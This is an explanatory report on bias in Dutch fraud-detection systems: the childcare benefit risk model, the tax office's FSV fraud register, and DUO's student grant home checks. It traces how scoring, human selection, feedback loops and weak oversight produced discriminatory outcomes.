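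A reviewer who can't see a score can't defer to it, which reduces the risk of automation bias. But the office registered these reviews in its system under the label "high risk", so staff who saw the label would have known that the applicant was under suspicion without knowing why. They couldn't go straight to the doubtful item and ask about it, so they requested a few documents or complete evidence for a longer period, depending on what they thought necessary. They also couldn't tell parents what had raised the doubt. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often got no answer.

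Reviewers also had no way to notice that nationality or a small parental contribution had made the difference in an application's score. Each saw one application at a time and decided only whether it met the rules. No one was asked whether the model should have selected it. The office seems to have learned from this, because when it designed a successor to the model in 2020, it planned to tell both the employee and the applicant why a case had been selected.

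In December 2024 the benefits office published a study of how staff had treated these applications, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*. Employees who had never worked on the model's cases went through 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half by other kinds of check. Two professors supervised the study's design. For childcare benefit, reviewers had sent a letter asking for documents in 448 of the 600 model cases. They got no reply or an incomplete one in 221 of those cases, and sent a reminder in only 71 of the 221.

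By law, the office could not stop a benefit until the deadline in a reminder had passed. For some kinds of check, however, it had a standard letter that gave the reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time. The researchers sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome. Among the 100 childcare cases that ended with the benefit stopped, 88 parents had not replied fully and 6 had received a reminder.

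The state secretary admitted that the office had wrongly corrected benefits when parents did not send their documents or when its own staff failed to record them properly. Those cases probably then went into the model's training data as incorrect applications. If so, the model was partly learning who had trouble with paperwork.

After a review, the employee could also mark the parent for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to a reviewer, whatever its score. Staff did this in 233 of the 600 childcare cases from the model, including 91 of the 100 stopped ones. The instructions did not settle when to use the mark, so the employee decided.

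The study's main conclusion was that staff did not treat the model's selections more harshly than other cases. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison for rent benefit was weak, because reviewers had often not really checked the cases in the comparison group. The childcare comparison, which used applicants who received large benefits, was better. There, reviewers phoned parents or nurseries somewhat more often in the model's cases and sent more reminders. This makes it unlikely that reviewers became harsher because the model had selected a case. It also means that the whole office was harsh, and the model's selections determined who was most exposed to that harshness.

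### What the office's own reviews of the model left out

While the model was in use, the office evaluated its technical performance, how staff handled the cases and what the reviews yielded, according to the state secretary. But until 2018 nobody examined the results as a whole or asked whether they still served the model's purpose. Staff began that work in 2018 and completed it only after the advisory committee asked questions in late 2019. The office already had the data it needed for the table of the top 1,000, since it recorded income, family situation and nationality, whereas the IRS does not record race.

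The data specialists saw the model's indicators and the reviewers saw the families, but neither group saw both. Together, they might have spotted the pattern. The state secretary and the ministry's analysis both concluded that the office needed regular feedback between the two groups. The office had no data department of its own when it built the model, and it did not document how it trained the model before March 2016. It completed the model's privacy assessment in March 2021, eight months after management had shut the model down for failing to meet privacy law.

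### Model, group investigations and the repayment rule

The affair involved three separate practices, which affected different, partly overlapping groups of people. Many accounts describe them together as an algorithm that falsely accused tens of thousands of parents.

When the model selected an application, an employee reviewed that one application. If it was a new application, the office held back payment until the review was over, which sometimes took months. If the parent already received the benefit and had asked for an increase, the office kept paying the old amount and held back only the increase. Amnesty describes the effect as a suspension of benefits, which is accurate only for new applicants.

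Employees started the group investigations themselves. A team called CAF, set up in 2013, looked for organisers of fraud, often childcare agencies. Its leads came from the police, municipal health services or other parts of the tax office, and included childminders' hours that didn't add up and many logins from one internet address. Staff then pulled the records of the parents involved, including their nationalities, which they took as a sign of how close-knit the group was. They decided what to do next at a fortnightly meeting, without a fixed policy.

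In two cases in 2014, staff went much further. After a tip about false gift deductions in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people, linked to a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam, they retrieved the data of all 6,047 Ghanaian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit. Their own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The office says it took no further action against this group, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens could not confirm this. In the other case, after investigators noticed renewed activity under two people's service numbers, staff retrieved the data of 363 Bulgarian applicants and decided to write to 246 of them.

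The office applied the all-or-nothing repayment rule regardless of what had led to the check. If a parent had left part of their own contribution unpaid, or a signature was missing from the contract, staff treated the whole benefit as undue. For example, a poor family with a childcare bill of €20,000 might receive 96% of it and have to pay the remaining €800. If it paid only €700, it would have to return €19,200, or 192 times the shortfall. A rich family with the same bill and shortfall would have to return €6,660. The rule therefore harmed poor families most, even where selection was fair. Many then lost the chance to pay in affordable instalments because the office labelled them as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Amnesty reports that the office applied this label by default when the debt exceeded €3,000. Of the model's 26,054 childcare selections, 3,085 ended with the label.

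| Practice | How many people it is known to have affected |
|---|---|
| Selection by the model | About 26,000 reviews of childcare applications and 66,000 of rent applications from 2014 to 2019, involving about 79,000 people |
| Group investigations | 232 families in the best-known case; the total is uncertain |
| Repaying everything for a small error | Unknown; 42,000 parents had come forward by June 2021 as victims of the affair as a whole |

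The number 26,000 has caused confusion because it is also the usual estimate of how many parents the tax office wrongly treated as deliberate fraudsters. Bouwmeester attributes those cases to a policy based on the algorithm, but the two figures match only by coincidence. The model selected more than 80,000 people over its whole life, and by early 2024 the compensation agency had recognised about 5,500 of them as victims of the childcare benefit affair. The government had paid 19,000 parents by mid-2021, so the model must have selected fewer than a third of the recognised victims.

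The 2024 study supports the same conclusion. Its childcare sample included a group chosen because they were victims. Excluding that group, 146 of the 500 parents picked by the model were recognised victims, compared with 145 of 500 in the comparison group. Being checked seems to have mattered more than how the office had chosen the case.

The three practices did overlap. Staff working on group investigations sometimes looked up the risk scores of the parents involved. In December 2021 the state secretary told parliament that the investigation team had not used the model, but four months later the ministry reported that a screening team involved in starting these investigations had added the scores to its assessments. The scores supported decisions that people had their own reasons for making, but the model did not choose which childcare agencies to investigate.

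### Objections and the courts

Parents could object to a decision, and the benefits office itself then reconsidered it. The nearly 93,000 applications that the model selected led to 3,700 objections, or 4%, and 334 court appeals. As in the American figures, the low number of complaints didn't mean that mistakes were rare. In the childcare sample of the 2024 study, 67 of the 600 parents the model had selected objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. Of the 100 whose benefit the office had stopped, 30 complained and 21 succeeded.

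About two-thirds of objections succeeded, which should have prompted someone to ask what was going wrong in the original reviews. But whoever handled an objection saw and corrected only that file. The ministry's analysis lists a fixed place for signals from citizens as one requirement for future evaluations of such a model. Objections did help end the model's use, but only through their volume. In November 2019 the office stopped running it because it needed the reviewers to work through the backlog of objections and complaints.

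The courts saw even less of the selection process. A judge had the decision, the parent's papers and the law, and had to decide whether the parent had met the conditions. In most cases something was missing. The Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, had long held that the law did not let the office scale the repayment to the size of the error, so a family that had paid nearly all of its contribution could have to repay the entire benefit. The court abandoned that reading in October 2019, and the office stopped applying the rule strictly at the same time. Until then, each parent's defeat in court confirmed to the office that it was applying the law correctly. Bouwmeester argues that weak control by the courts and parliament helps to explain why the scandal lasted so long.

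The judges could have ended the all-or-nothing rule years earlier. But they could hardly have found the disparity in selection, because no parent could show why the model had picked them, and a wrongly selected parent with an incomplete file would have lost their case anyway.

### Warnings from inside the office and from the ombudsman

In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, examined the group investigation of a childminding agency in Eindhoven. She concluded in an internal memo that the office had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents. She had access to the full file, which no court or parent had. But the memo was not binding, managers did not follow it, and it became public only in 2020. Following her advice would still have left the model running, because it concerned only one investigation.

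The national ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, came across the practices three times. In 2013 the deputy ombudsman questioned the nationality indicator. After hearing the office's explanation, he accepted that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but warned that they could be in effect. Settling that question required counting who was being selected, which the office did six years later.

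In August 2017 the ombudsman published a report on 232 families who had used the Eindhoven agency and lost their benefit. It called the office's treatment of them disproportionately harsh. The ombudsman could see the files and talk to the parents, but has no power to impose a remedy. The report dealt with one group investigation, so the matter could be treated as an isolated case.

The ombudsman's third inquiry came closest to examining the model. It began in February 2018 and covered the risk profiles that the office used to select applications for childcare benefit. The office explained the scoring and wrote that it did not select applicants because of a second nationality or a migration background. This was correct about second nationalities, but not having Dutch nationality still raised an applicant's score at the time. The ombudsman dropped the inquiry in December 2018, and the data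 protection authority, which had begun its own inquiry, obtained the documents.

### The data protection authority and the fine

The authority's investigation began with people who could see many parents' cases at once and notice what neither parents nor reviewers could have seen from a single case. The childminding agency in Eindhoven had discovered in 2016 that the tax office was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet, according to the tax news site Nextens. A nursery in Almere raised the alarm after the office stopped benefits for half of the nursery's parents, almost all of them of foreign descent.

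Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens received its first tip in April 2017 and asked the tax office about it. In July 2017 the tax office replied that it held no data on the second nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to select anyone for extra checks. Both statements were untrue, and the director of the benefits office corrected them in April 2019, when investigators visited with the power to demand documents and inspect the systems. Nextens' *Fiscus werkte tegen in het onderzoek van de Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* reports that the regulator's chairman, Aleid Wolfsen, later said the tax office had misled the authority several times.

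Of all the outside reviewers, the authority saw the most of the model. It obtained eight scorecards, which listed the indicators and their points. But it was investigating the use of nationality under privacy law, so its report explains how the model used that indicator and does not cover the far larger disparity by income. The report came out in July 2020, eight months after the model's last run and in the same month that management formally shut it down. In December 2021 the authority fined the finance ministry €2.75 million, according to the IT news site Computable. The state secretary for finance had already accepted the authority's conclusions.

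### The parliamentary inquiries of 2020 and 2024

Parliament had known about the model since 2013 but had not seen its results. The table with the 82.3% figure went to the advisory committee in December 2019 and was released through freedom of information requests a year later. It became a political issue only in November 2021, when an opposition member confronted the state secretary with it in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer. The state secretary then sent parliament more than 70 documents about the model.

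By that time parliament had held its first inquiry. A committee appointed in July 2020 questioned ministers and officials in public and published its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that December. The committee could demand the papers and testimony that individual parents never got, and its report led the whole government to resign in January 2021. But the report was about how the state had treated parents, above all through the repayment rule and the hunt for fraud. Both the model and the strict rule had been out of use for a year when the report came out.

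The second inquiry, which covered fraud policy and public services more broadly, did examine the model. Its February 2024 report, *Blind to People and the Law*, found that the office had made no statistical correction for bias, lacked statistically relevant risk indicators and had spread unlawfully processed data and scores. It concluded that the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. It also found that the office had confused the chance of a mistake in an application with the chance of fraud, which helps explain how a tool meant to spare parents large bills could expose them to such bills.

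### Compensation

In December 2020 the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent whom the tax office had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 42,000 parents had come forward and 19,000 had received that amount or more, according to Amnesty International. Calculating each parent's losses has been much slower, because the procedure is complicated and political demands kept changing.

The scheme pays for the effects of the strict rule and for the office's prejudiced treatment of parents, including when these followed a selection by the model, but it does not pay for the selection itself. A parent whom the model picked because of a low income or a recent service number, and who waited three months for a first payment but then received the full amount, has no claim. Amnesty has called for separate compensation for discrimination for everyone whom the model selected partly because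 they were not Dutch. That could involve roughly as many people as the ministry counted without Dutch nationality among those whom staff reviewed. There were about 20,000 of them, some 4,000 reviewed for childcare benefit and 17,000 for rent benefit, with some people in both groups.

In December 2024, the benefits office left open whether people should be compensated for the use of the model. It said that the government should weigh the new study together with all the earlier reports when deciding, and that it was watching how similar schemes developed at the tax office and the student finance agency. The study found that reviewers treated the model's cases no more harshly than others, which will probably count against a payment. But it compared only what happened after selection, and the researchers deliberately did not judge whether the model's selections were justified.

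## The Dutch tax office's fraud blacklist

The people who reviewed the childcare model's selections did not know why it had picked an application. Elsewhere in the Dutch tax office, staff could look a person up in a register of suspected fraud and see whether a colleague already had doubts about them. The office used this register, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV, or "fraud signalling facility"), from 2013 to February 2020. Computer searches prompted many of the entries, but employees decided whom to suspect, so the bias came partly from staff.

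FSV grew out of an application in the small-business division, where staff had logged tips about "facilitators", such as tax preparers who file false returns for many clients. A central register made sense for that purpose, because one false deduction looks like a mistake until several offices notice that the same preparer filed dozens of them. FSV took over the old entries and grew to hold half a million, dating from 2000 to 2020, on at least 244,273 people (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2021). Press reports usually give 270,000, which Nextens says includes both private taxpayers and small businesses.

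### Who could add a name

Three divisions added entries to the register (private taxpayers, small businesses and benefits), and they had no common instructions for doing so. Benefits staff judged whether a tip was worth investigating before entering it. The other two divisions entered tips at once and judged them later, and a tip they dismissed stayed visible with the status "closed". These findings come from PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Toeslagen* (2021), one of several studies that the tax office commissioned from the consulting firm after closing the register.

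The private taxpayers' division made 158,727 entries about 114,978 people from 2014 to 2019. PwC's *Onderzoek effecten FSV Particulieren* (2021) sorts them by reason:

| Reason for the entry | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Staff suspected fraud when the return came in | 58% | Strikingly high medical costs |
| Another public body asked for information | 14% | A municipality checks a welfare applicant's finances |
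| Tip from inside the tax office | 13% | Investigators link a group of clients to a dishonest preparer |
| Tip from outside | 11% | An anonymous message about false deductions |
| Other or unknown | 4% | – |

About 14,000 of these people were on the register only because another public body had asked about them. The benefits division used the same category for nearly everything that wasn't a fraud tip. It used the category to register people who had reported their identity stolen, objected to a decision, or called to ask how long the office would take to check their papers.

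Each entry had fixed fields, checkboxes, a free-text field and room for attachments. For about 13,000 of the private taxpayers, staff had recorded ethnicity, medical details, a criminal past or nationality, and some entries included passport scans. About 4,500 employees could read the register in its early years. It kept no log of who had viewed, changed or exported an entry, and PwC found hundreds of copies on the private taxpayers' division's shared drives.

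### Why people could not find out or object

The government told the Dutch House of Representatives that the software had no function for deleting old entries. Staff eventually deleted everything from before 2014 but kept a backup. Of the 114,978 private taxpayers, only 345 had all their entries removed. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, staff often didn't record when an investigation found no fraud, so the suspicion remained.

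The Politico article *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that people on the list could not find out why they were there or defend themselves. Many of them received a letter asking for proof of a deduction. They could contest a correction to their return, but they could not object to an FSV entry because it was an internal note, not a decision. Someone could therefore successfully defend a deduction and still be on the register as a suspect.

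### Nationality, surnames and appearance

Most entries for private taxpayers began at what the office called "the gate". Computer queries picked out returns that differed sharply from the norm, such as those with high deductions relative to income. An analyst then looked at each one and could release it, send it to an ordinary audit team if it looked like a mistake, or give it code 1043 and send it to an intensive team if it looked like fraud. One employee therefore judged whether an unusual return was a mistake or fraud before anyone had asked the taxpayer about it.

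Analysts worked from a manual, the Belastingdienst's *Handleiding voor analisten fraude query's IH* (2014), which had instructions for each fraud query and a list of suspect tax preparers. PwC found, and the government confirmed to the Tweede Kamer, that the old rules for donations and medical costs based fraud risk partly on nationality and age. The manual also singled out medical costs claimed by people whose surnames end in -ic, an ending common in the former Yugoslavia. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the state secretary called this an example of institutional racism but rejected the term racism in the sense of a belief in racial superiority. Using surnames as a proxy can pick out people whom nationality would not, including people who were born Dutch.

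Staff used similar grounds in e-mails and notes. PwC came across dozens of cases in which someone based a fraud risk on nationality or appearance. When the state secretary asked what "appearance" meant, PwC listed being aged 18 to 35, looking non-Western, being male and owning expensive cars, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. CAF, the team that investigated childcare agencies and other suspected facilitators, sometimes focused on nationality too. One of its files contained more than 35 spreadsheets listing people's first and second nationalities, with an analysis of deduction sizes by nationality. PwC saw staff use such analyses to choose which groups' returns to investigate further.

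How common this was is unclear. The list sent to parliament has 26 situations, but PwC's *Werkdocument* (2022) warns that it was never meant to be complete. The researchers noted these cases while studying something else and did not examine how much the remarks influenced who was selected, so 26 is a minimum and can't be turned into a rate. The manual is stronger evidence than the e-mails, because an instruction reaches every analyst who works on that query. Even for that query, nobody has established how many people analysts picked for their name or nationality rather than for their deductions.

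### How one suspicion led to the next

Suppose a woman claims high medical costs in her return for 2014.

1. A query picks out the return, and an analyst suspects fraud and gives it code 1043. The intensive team writes to her for proof, and staff enter her in FSV.
2. The code covers that tax year and the next five. Each year the queries pick out her return because of the code, even if she claims nothing unusual.
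3. An analyst looks at the new return and decides whether to lift the code. If the code stays, she gets another letter and FSV gets another entry.

The chain could also start in the register. A tip in FSV might lead to an investigation, and the investigator could add code 1043 for later or earlier years. Almost 26,000 people got the code this way, and 5,608 of them then got a new FSV entry in a later tax year.

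Analysts were supposed to remove the code once a return had proved correct. The code stayed in place for about 7,400 people after the office had accepted their previous year's return, although PwC notes that some of them may have given new cause for suspicion. Returns with the code took an average of 257 days to settle, compared with 150 days for returns with neither a code nor an investigation.

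The results of these audits should have been used to correct the register, FSV, but Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the divisions for private taxpayers and small businesses generally did not record their findings there. Sending a taxpayer a new letter of questions added an entry, which stayed in the register even if the answer was satisfactory.

The analysts' suspicions often led to corrections. PwC estimates that the office investigated the returns of about 78,200 people in this group and corrected those of about 60,100, or 77%. But a correction shows only that a return contained an error, not that the person committed fraud. Staff checked the returns of the other 18,000 or so people and changed nothing, yet nearly all of them stayed on the register.

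The benefits office had its own version of the code, a monitoring list. About half of the 9,084 people it had entered in FSV went on this list. They stayed on it for 4.8 years on average, and an employee had to handle every new application or change they made. PwC estimates that staff found that about 1,200 of the 9,084 were entitled to their benefits, but that 400 of these stayed on the list.

### What the marker did to the next reviewer

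A reviewer who opens a return already marked as possible fraud may read a missing receipt as concealment, when the same gap in an unmarked file would look like poor record-keeping. Repeated entries make this worse, because five entries look like five reasons for suspicion even if four exist only because of the first. Because the register seldom recorded outcomes, a reviewer couldn't tell whether an earlier suspicion had been confirmed or had proved unfounded.

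PwC found mixed evidence that fraud markings influenced reviewers. In the 480 files it studied from the private taxpayers' division, it found no sign that the FSV register had shaped conclusions about returns. Staff mentioned the register in the reasons for fewer than 1% of corrections, and they usually documented their reasons well. This is evidence against the claim that reviewers looked people up in the register and ruled against them because they were listed. It is weaker evidence about the code used to mark returns, because the intensive team received these returns on suspicion of fraud and had no unmarked returns to judge by the same standard.

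The effect is much clearer in debt collection. FSV had a box marked "1x1", which staff ticked to send a debt to a specialised collection team because fraud was possible. They ticked it for 40% of the private taxpayers in FSV. Some collectors took the tick as proof of fraud, and fraud disqualified people from having part of a tax debt written off or joining a voluntary debt settlement. PwC estimates that about 5,000 people asked for such relief after they were entered in FSV, and that the office refused about 3,900 people with a tick although nobody had concluded that they acted with intent or gross negligence. Some refusals may have had other reasons, but PwC thought the number was too large to be a coincidence.

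For benefit debts, collectors were supposed to ask the benefits team whether the person was to blame. When they were busy, they sometimes looked for the tick in FSV instead, treating a colleague's request for a closer look as if it were the result of one. *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025), which applies safety engineering methods to the affair, traces this to the box meaning different things to those who ticked it and those who read it.

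The box marked "fraud" also meant different things in different offices. In the private taxpayers' division, it meant that an investigation was under way. In the benefits office, it could mean intent or gross negligence, and staff sometimes ticked it even for people they had found entitled to the money.

Different divisions could also reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. One taxpayer with debts of about €60,000 said that a former partner had used their login to claim benefits and tax refunds. The private taxpayers' division believed this, but still decided to select both people's future returns for checks. The benefits office held that there could be no victim in identity fraud between former partners, and it kept to this view after messages from the other division.

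In about 250 cases, the benefits office stopped a payment on the day it made the FSV entry, without any investigation. Of the roughly 5,800 people it found to have received money wrongly, about 4,000 had no report in their file explaining why. Many of the existing reports showed that the original finding had been softened, which PwC credits to second readings by coordinators, of whom there were too few.

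PwC concluded that FSV was one cause of the harm to people on benefits, and that the root cause was the office's inconsistent handling of cases, with each person's information scattered across about ten systems. That seems fair, but careless handling by one team would have done less damage if thousands of people elsewhere hadn't been able to read that team's suspicions.

### From the register to the risk models

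Staff also requested FSV data for analyses that helped select new cases. PwC found FSV data in RAM, the small-business division's risk analysis environment, and warned that these analyses mixed proven fraud with suspicion.

Suppose two groups have 1,000 taxpayers each, and 20 people in each group commit fraud. Staff watch the first group more closely and enter 100 of its members in the register, but only 25 from the second. A model that treats an entry as fraud rates the first group as four times as risky (10% against 2.5%), although the true rate is 2% in both. Removing nationality from the model's inputs doesn't solve this, because the model still learns from the staff's suspicions and can predict them from a surname, an address or a low income. If the office then tests the model on the same register, it does well because it gives high scores to people staff already suspected. The next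 audits go mainly to the first group and produce more entries for it.

Enbergs and colleagues describe a "runaway feedback loop" in the benefits office. They say the office used data from the monitoring list to train and test risk models until 2019, while the models flagged anything new about people on the list for a manual check. The monitoring list was separate from FSV, though accounts of the affair often treat them as one. *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* reports that being on the blacklist raised a parent's childcare risk score. PwC found that, as far as was known, FSV did not feed the benefits risk model, and that the model's selections did not put people in FSV. Both accounts could be partly right if people in FSV were added to the monitoring list as a result, and that list then supplied the training data.

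### Closure, the fine and redress

The tax office had reason to act earlier. PwC cites studies, including one by the office in 2018, that found the register's wide access and long storage at odds with privacy principles. In 2020 the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws revealed the blacklists. On 27 February that year, the office concluded that FSV did not meet European privacy law and switched it off. Analysts continued selecting returns at the gate until October 2020, according to answers to the Tweede Kamer. The office published the 2020 manual in January 2021, but the references to nationality were in earlier editions, which became public only after PwC had obtained them for its research.

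In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the tax office €3.7 million. The EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*, a notice from the board of European privacy regulators, gives the breakdown:

| Violation | Fine |
|---|---|
| No legal basis for processing the data | €1,000,000 |
| No specific purpose set in advance | €750,000 |
| Incorrect and outdated information | €750,000 |
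| Poor security | €500,000 |
| Waiting more than a year to consult the internal privacy supervisor | €450,000 |
| Storing the data far too long | €250,000 |

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recorded in its decision that the minister did not dispute the facts and acknowledged the violations. The authority also wrote of years of negligence and a discriminatory way of working, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. But the fine punished the office for keeping the register badly and without a legal basis, and none of its six amounts was for discrimination in choosing whom to audit.

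Redress has been slow. After PwC's *Onderzoek Query's aan de Poort* (2022), the state secretary promised to reassess how analysts had selected certain returns. The tax office's *Stappenplan* limits the reassessment to people who were in FSV because a query about medical costs or donations had led to code 1043. In May 2023, more than three years after FSV's closure, the state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that the office should never have used FSV and that a compensation policy was still in preparation.

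According to questions from members of parliament, a court ruling on the taxes of the As-Soennah mosque in The Hague found that discrimination could not be ruled out and that the tax office had shown a "heightened interest" in donations to mosques. The state secretary told the Tweede Kamer that tax secrecy prevented any comment. The questions don't mention FSV, so the ruling is weak evidence about the register itself, although donations were among the deductions for which the old manual treated nationality as a sign of fraud.

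The tax office was still under intensified supervision in March 2026, when the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, wrote to the state secretary about its reassessment of how the office organises privacy protection (*Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst*, 2026).

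## Home checks on Dutch students: a score followed by selection by hand

It is hard to tell how much of the bias in the tax office's fraud register came from computer queries and how much from the analysts who went through the results. At DUO (Dienst Uitvoering Onderwijs), the agency that pays Dutch students' grants, a computer scored the students and staff then picked names by hand. Researchers could separate the computer's part in the bias from the staff's because they had figures on students' backgrounds before and after staff made their picks.

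Students who live away from their parents get about €200 a month more than those who live at home. Some claim the larger grant while still living with their parents. DUO checked for this by visiting almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023, and accused almost 10,000 of fraud, according to DutchNews.nl (2024).

### A score from three characteristics

DUO developed its risk profile in 2010, after a pilot with regional fraud investigators. The people involved chose the criteria from experience and common sense, according to *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a report DUO commissioned from Algorithm Audit, a non-profit that tests algorithms for bias. They set the weights using data on 934 students, but nobody recorded how they had chosen those students. If investigators had picked them on suspicion, the weights would have carried that suspicion into every later score.

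The formula is short:

risk score = R1 × (R2 + R3)

R1 depends on the type of education and is 1.2 for the two lower levels of vocational education, 1.1 for the two higher levels, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. R2 comes from a table that combines the student's age with the distance between the student's postcode and the parents'. Younger students and those living closer to their parents generally get more points. R3 adds up to 30 points for older students who left home young and have stayed at the same address.

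Scores run from 0 to 180, and DUO treated 60 or more as high risk. If two students each have 55 points for R2 and R3 together, the one in lower vocational education scores 66, which is high risk, and the one at university scores 44, which is average. A student whose distance from their parents is unknown gets no real score and goes into a separate category.

### How staff picked names

Unlike the reviewers of the Dutch childcare model, who saw neither the score nor the reason for it, DUO's staff saw each student's score, name, sex, date of birth, address and school, and both parents' addresses. Each employee received a list of students in one region, sorted by score.

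The employee first removed students whom the instructions exempted, including single parents, couples of about the same age who had registered together, and residents of student houses. DUO had checked 366 students in Groningen student houses in 2013 and found little misuse. Such checks were also practically and legally difficult, so it stopped doing them.

The employee then worked down the list, picking students for a home visit until the region's quota was full. The instructions allowed departures from the order. Among students in the three highest risk categories, staff were to pick those who had registered:

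- near their parents' home
- with a family with small children, or with very old people who were not relatives
- at an address with less than about 12 square metres per resident, or with an odd mix of residents
- more than an hour and a half's travel from their school, without an internship to explain it
- in a building not meant for housing

A young student living with relatives could also move up the list despite a lower score. DutchNews.nl reports that living with a brother or an aunt counted as a sign of risk, although the law entitles such students to the larger grant. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that investigators also looked at students' social media.

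An outside firm visited the student's home and reported to DUO, which decided whether the student had misused the grant. Students could file an objection with DUO and then go to court.

### How investigators learned the students' backgrounds

The first figures came from lawyers who had defended 376 students against DUO. In June 2023 the news programme NOS op 3, the journalists' collective Investico and the higher education press agency reported that 367 of those students had a migration background. DUO answered that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, as the Dutch Ministry of Education told parliament. When members of the Tweede Kamer (2023) asked the minister whether he trusted that statement, he said he did.

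The statement was true of the algorithm, but it left out the effect of the criteria and the work of the staff. DUO had made the same omission in 2019, when the childcare benefit affair prompted it to check the profile for direct discrimination. DUO concluded that there was none, and Algorithm Audit found no sign that anyone had looked at indirect effects. Although the criteria had been public since 2012, Algorithm Audit also found no sign that parliament, the ministry, journalists or lawyers had pointed out the risk of bias. The weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, however, reported that DUO had ignored warnings.

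DUO stopped using the profile in 2023, and the ministry and DUO each commissioned an investigation. DUO held no data on students' backgrounds, so PwC's *Onderzoek misbruik uitwonendenbeurs* (2024) used the make-up of neighbourhoods instead. It found that DUO had more often checked students in neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background. Algorithm Audit, the other investigator, rejected this method because students may differ greatly from their neighbours.

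Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, matched DUO's student records to its own data on where the students and their parents were born. It returned only totals for groups of students, rounded to the nearest ten, and left out the smallest groups, so DUO and Algorithm Audit never learned any individual's background. The totals arrived in May 2024, two months after the first reports, and covered more than 300,000 students from several years.

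In these data, a student has a non-European background if they were born outside Europe, or if they were born in the Netherlands and a parent was born outside Europe. Grandchildren of migrants count as Dutch.

### The share at each stage

Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) follows the students who held the grant in February 2014 and February 2019 through the process. After 2015, only vocational students could newly qualify, so the 2019 group is smaller and has a different make-up.

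| Stage | Students, 2014 | Non-European background, 2014 | Students, 2019 | Non-European background, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All grant holders | 248,650 | 22.0% | 50,230 | about 39% |
| High scores | 42,800 | 36.0% | 14,850 | 37.7% |
| Picked by hand and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% | 740 | 69.1% |
| Misuse found | 1,240 | 86.3% | 330 | 75.8% |

Another 6.3% of the 2014 grant holders had a European migration background, but the large disparity was among students with a non-European background. A separate breakdown for 2014 lists 3,180 selected students instead of 2,810, perhaps because it includes some whom nobody managed to visit. The share with a non-European background is 63% in both.

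Selection by hand widened the gap in both years. In 2014 the profile raised the share of students with a non-European background from 22% to 36%, and staff raised it to 63%. Following the scores more closely would not have raised it that far. Even in the highest risk category, only 43.5% of students had a non-European background, so picking at random from that category would have produced a much smaller disparity.

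The difference is clearest among students whom the profile had rated as high risk. Staff picked about 11.5% of those with a non-European background and 2.3% of the rest. Compared with only the students of Dutch origin, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be on the list for a visit. Among students with low scores, the ratio was 1.8.

In 2019 nearly the whole gap arose when staff selected students by hand. The profile gave high scores to students with a non-European background about as often as to others, mainly because many of them had parents with no known address and so could not be scored. Among the students it could score, the profile still raised the share with a non-European background from about 30% to 37.7%, and staff then nearly doubled that share.

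### What in the instructions widened the gap

The profile's criteria were proxies for background. In 2014, 63.3% of students in lower vocational education had a non-European background, compared with 13.2% at university. Students living near their parents were also much more likely to have a non-European background. The age criterion had the opposite effect, because the profile gave younger students more points and students with a non-European background tended to be older, but this didn't cancel out the effects of education and distance.

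The score already included how close students lived to their parents. Employees who followed the instructions for selecting students by hand then counted it again, as if it were new evidence. In 2014, students who shared a postcode but not a house number with their parents had an average risk score 3.7 times the overall average, and their chance of a home visit was 8.3 times the average.

Other instructions could have had a similar effect. They directed staff's attention to students who lived with relatives or in crowded homes, and exempted those in student houses. If students with a non-European background lived more often with an aunt and less often in student houses, staff could have widened the gap by following the instructions exactly.

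Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual employees were prejudiced. This is weak evidence that none were, because Algorithm Audit did not investigate how the bias arose during selection, and the totals it received could not show why an employee had picked a name. The lists showed students' names, which can suggest their backgrounds. Algorithm Audit recommended considering lists without names, and not using the same criterion in more than one step. Giving staff the same list with and without names would help show how much the names mattered.

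### Whether misuse explains the gap

The 2014 figures give some support to the staff's choices. DUO found misuse in about 60% of its visits to students with a non-European background and about 17% of its visits to other students. By the hit-rate standard of fairness, staff seem to have picked the other students on weaker evidence.

That argument relies on DUO's findings being right, and Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the home visits were biased. Even if every finding was right, the gap between the groups is hard to explain by differences in misuse alone. DUO found misuse by about 2.0% of all grant holders with a non-European background and about 0.09% of all others. It could have caught the same share of misusers in both groups only if misuse was about 22 times as common in the first group.

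A random check of 387 students in 2014 put overall misuse at 3.6%. If one group misused the grant 22 times as often as the other, their rates would be roughly 14% and 0.6%. The sample contained only about 14 misusers, too few to compare the groups, and Algorithm Audit concluded that the data could not show whether one group misused the grant more often. But a difference that large seems unlikely, so at least part of the disparity is probably bias.

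Among students without any misuse, those with a non-European background were three times as likely as those of Dutch origin to get a home visit.

The random checks also cast doubt on the profile. In the samples from 2014 and 2017, Algorithm Audit found no consistent link between misuse and either education or age. Only distance had a reasonably solid link to misuse, and only for some distances.

### Objections and court cases

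Between 79% and 85% of the students who objected in 2014, 2019, 2021 and 2022 had a non-European background, roughly matching their share of the misuse findings. DUO upheld objections equally often whatever the student's background. The objection stage therefore added no bias but, like appeals at the IRS, couldn't correct the selection.

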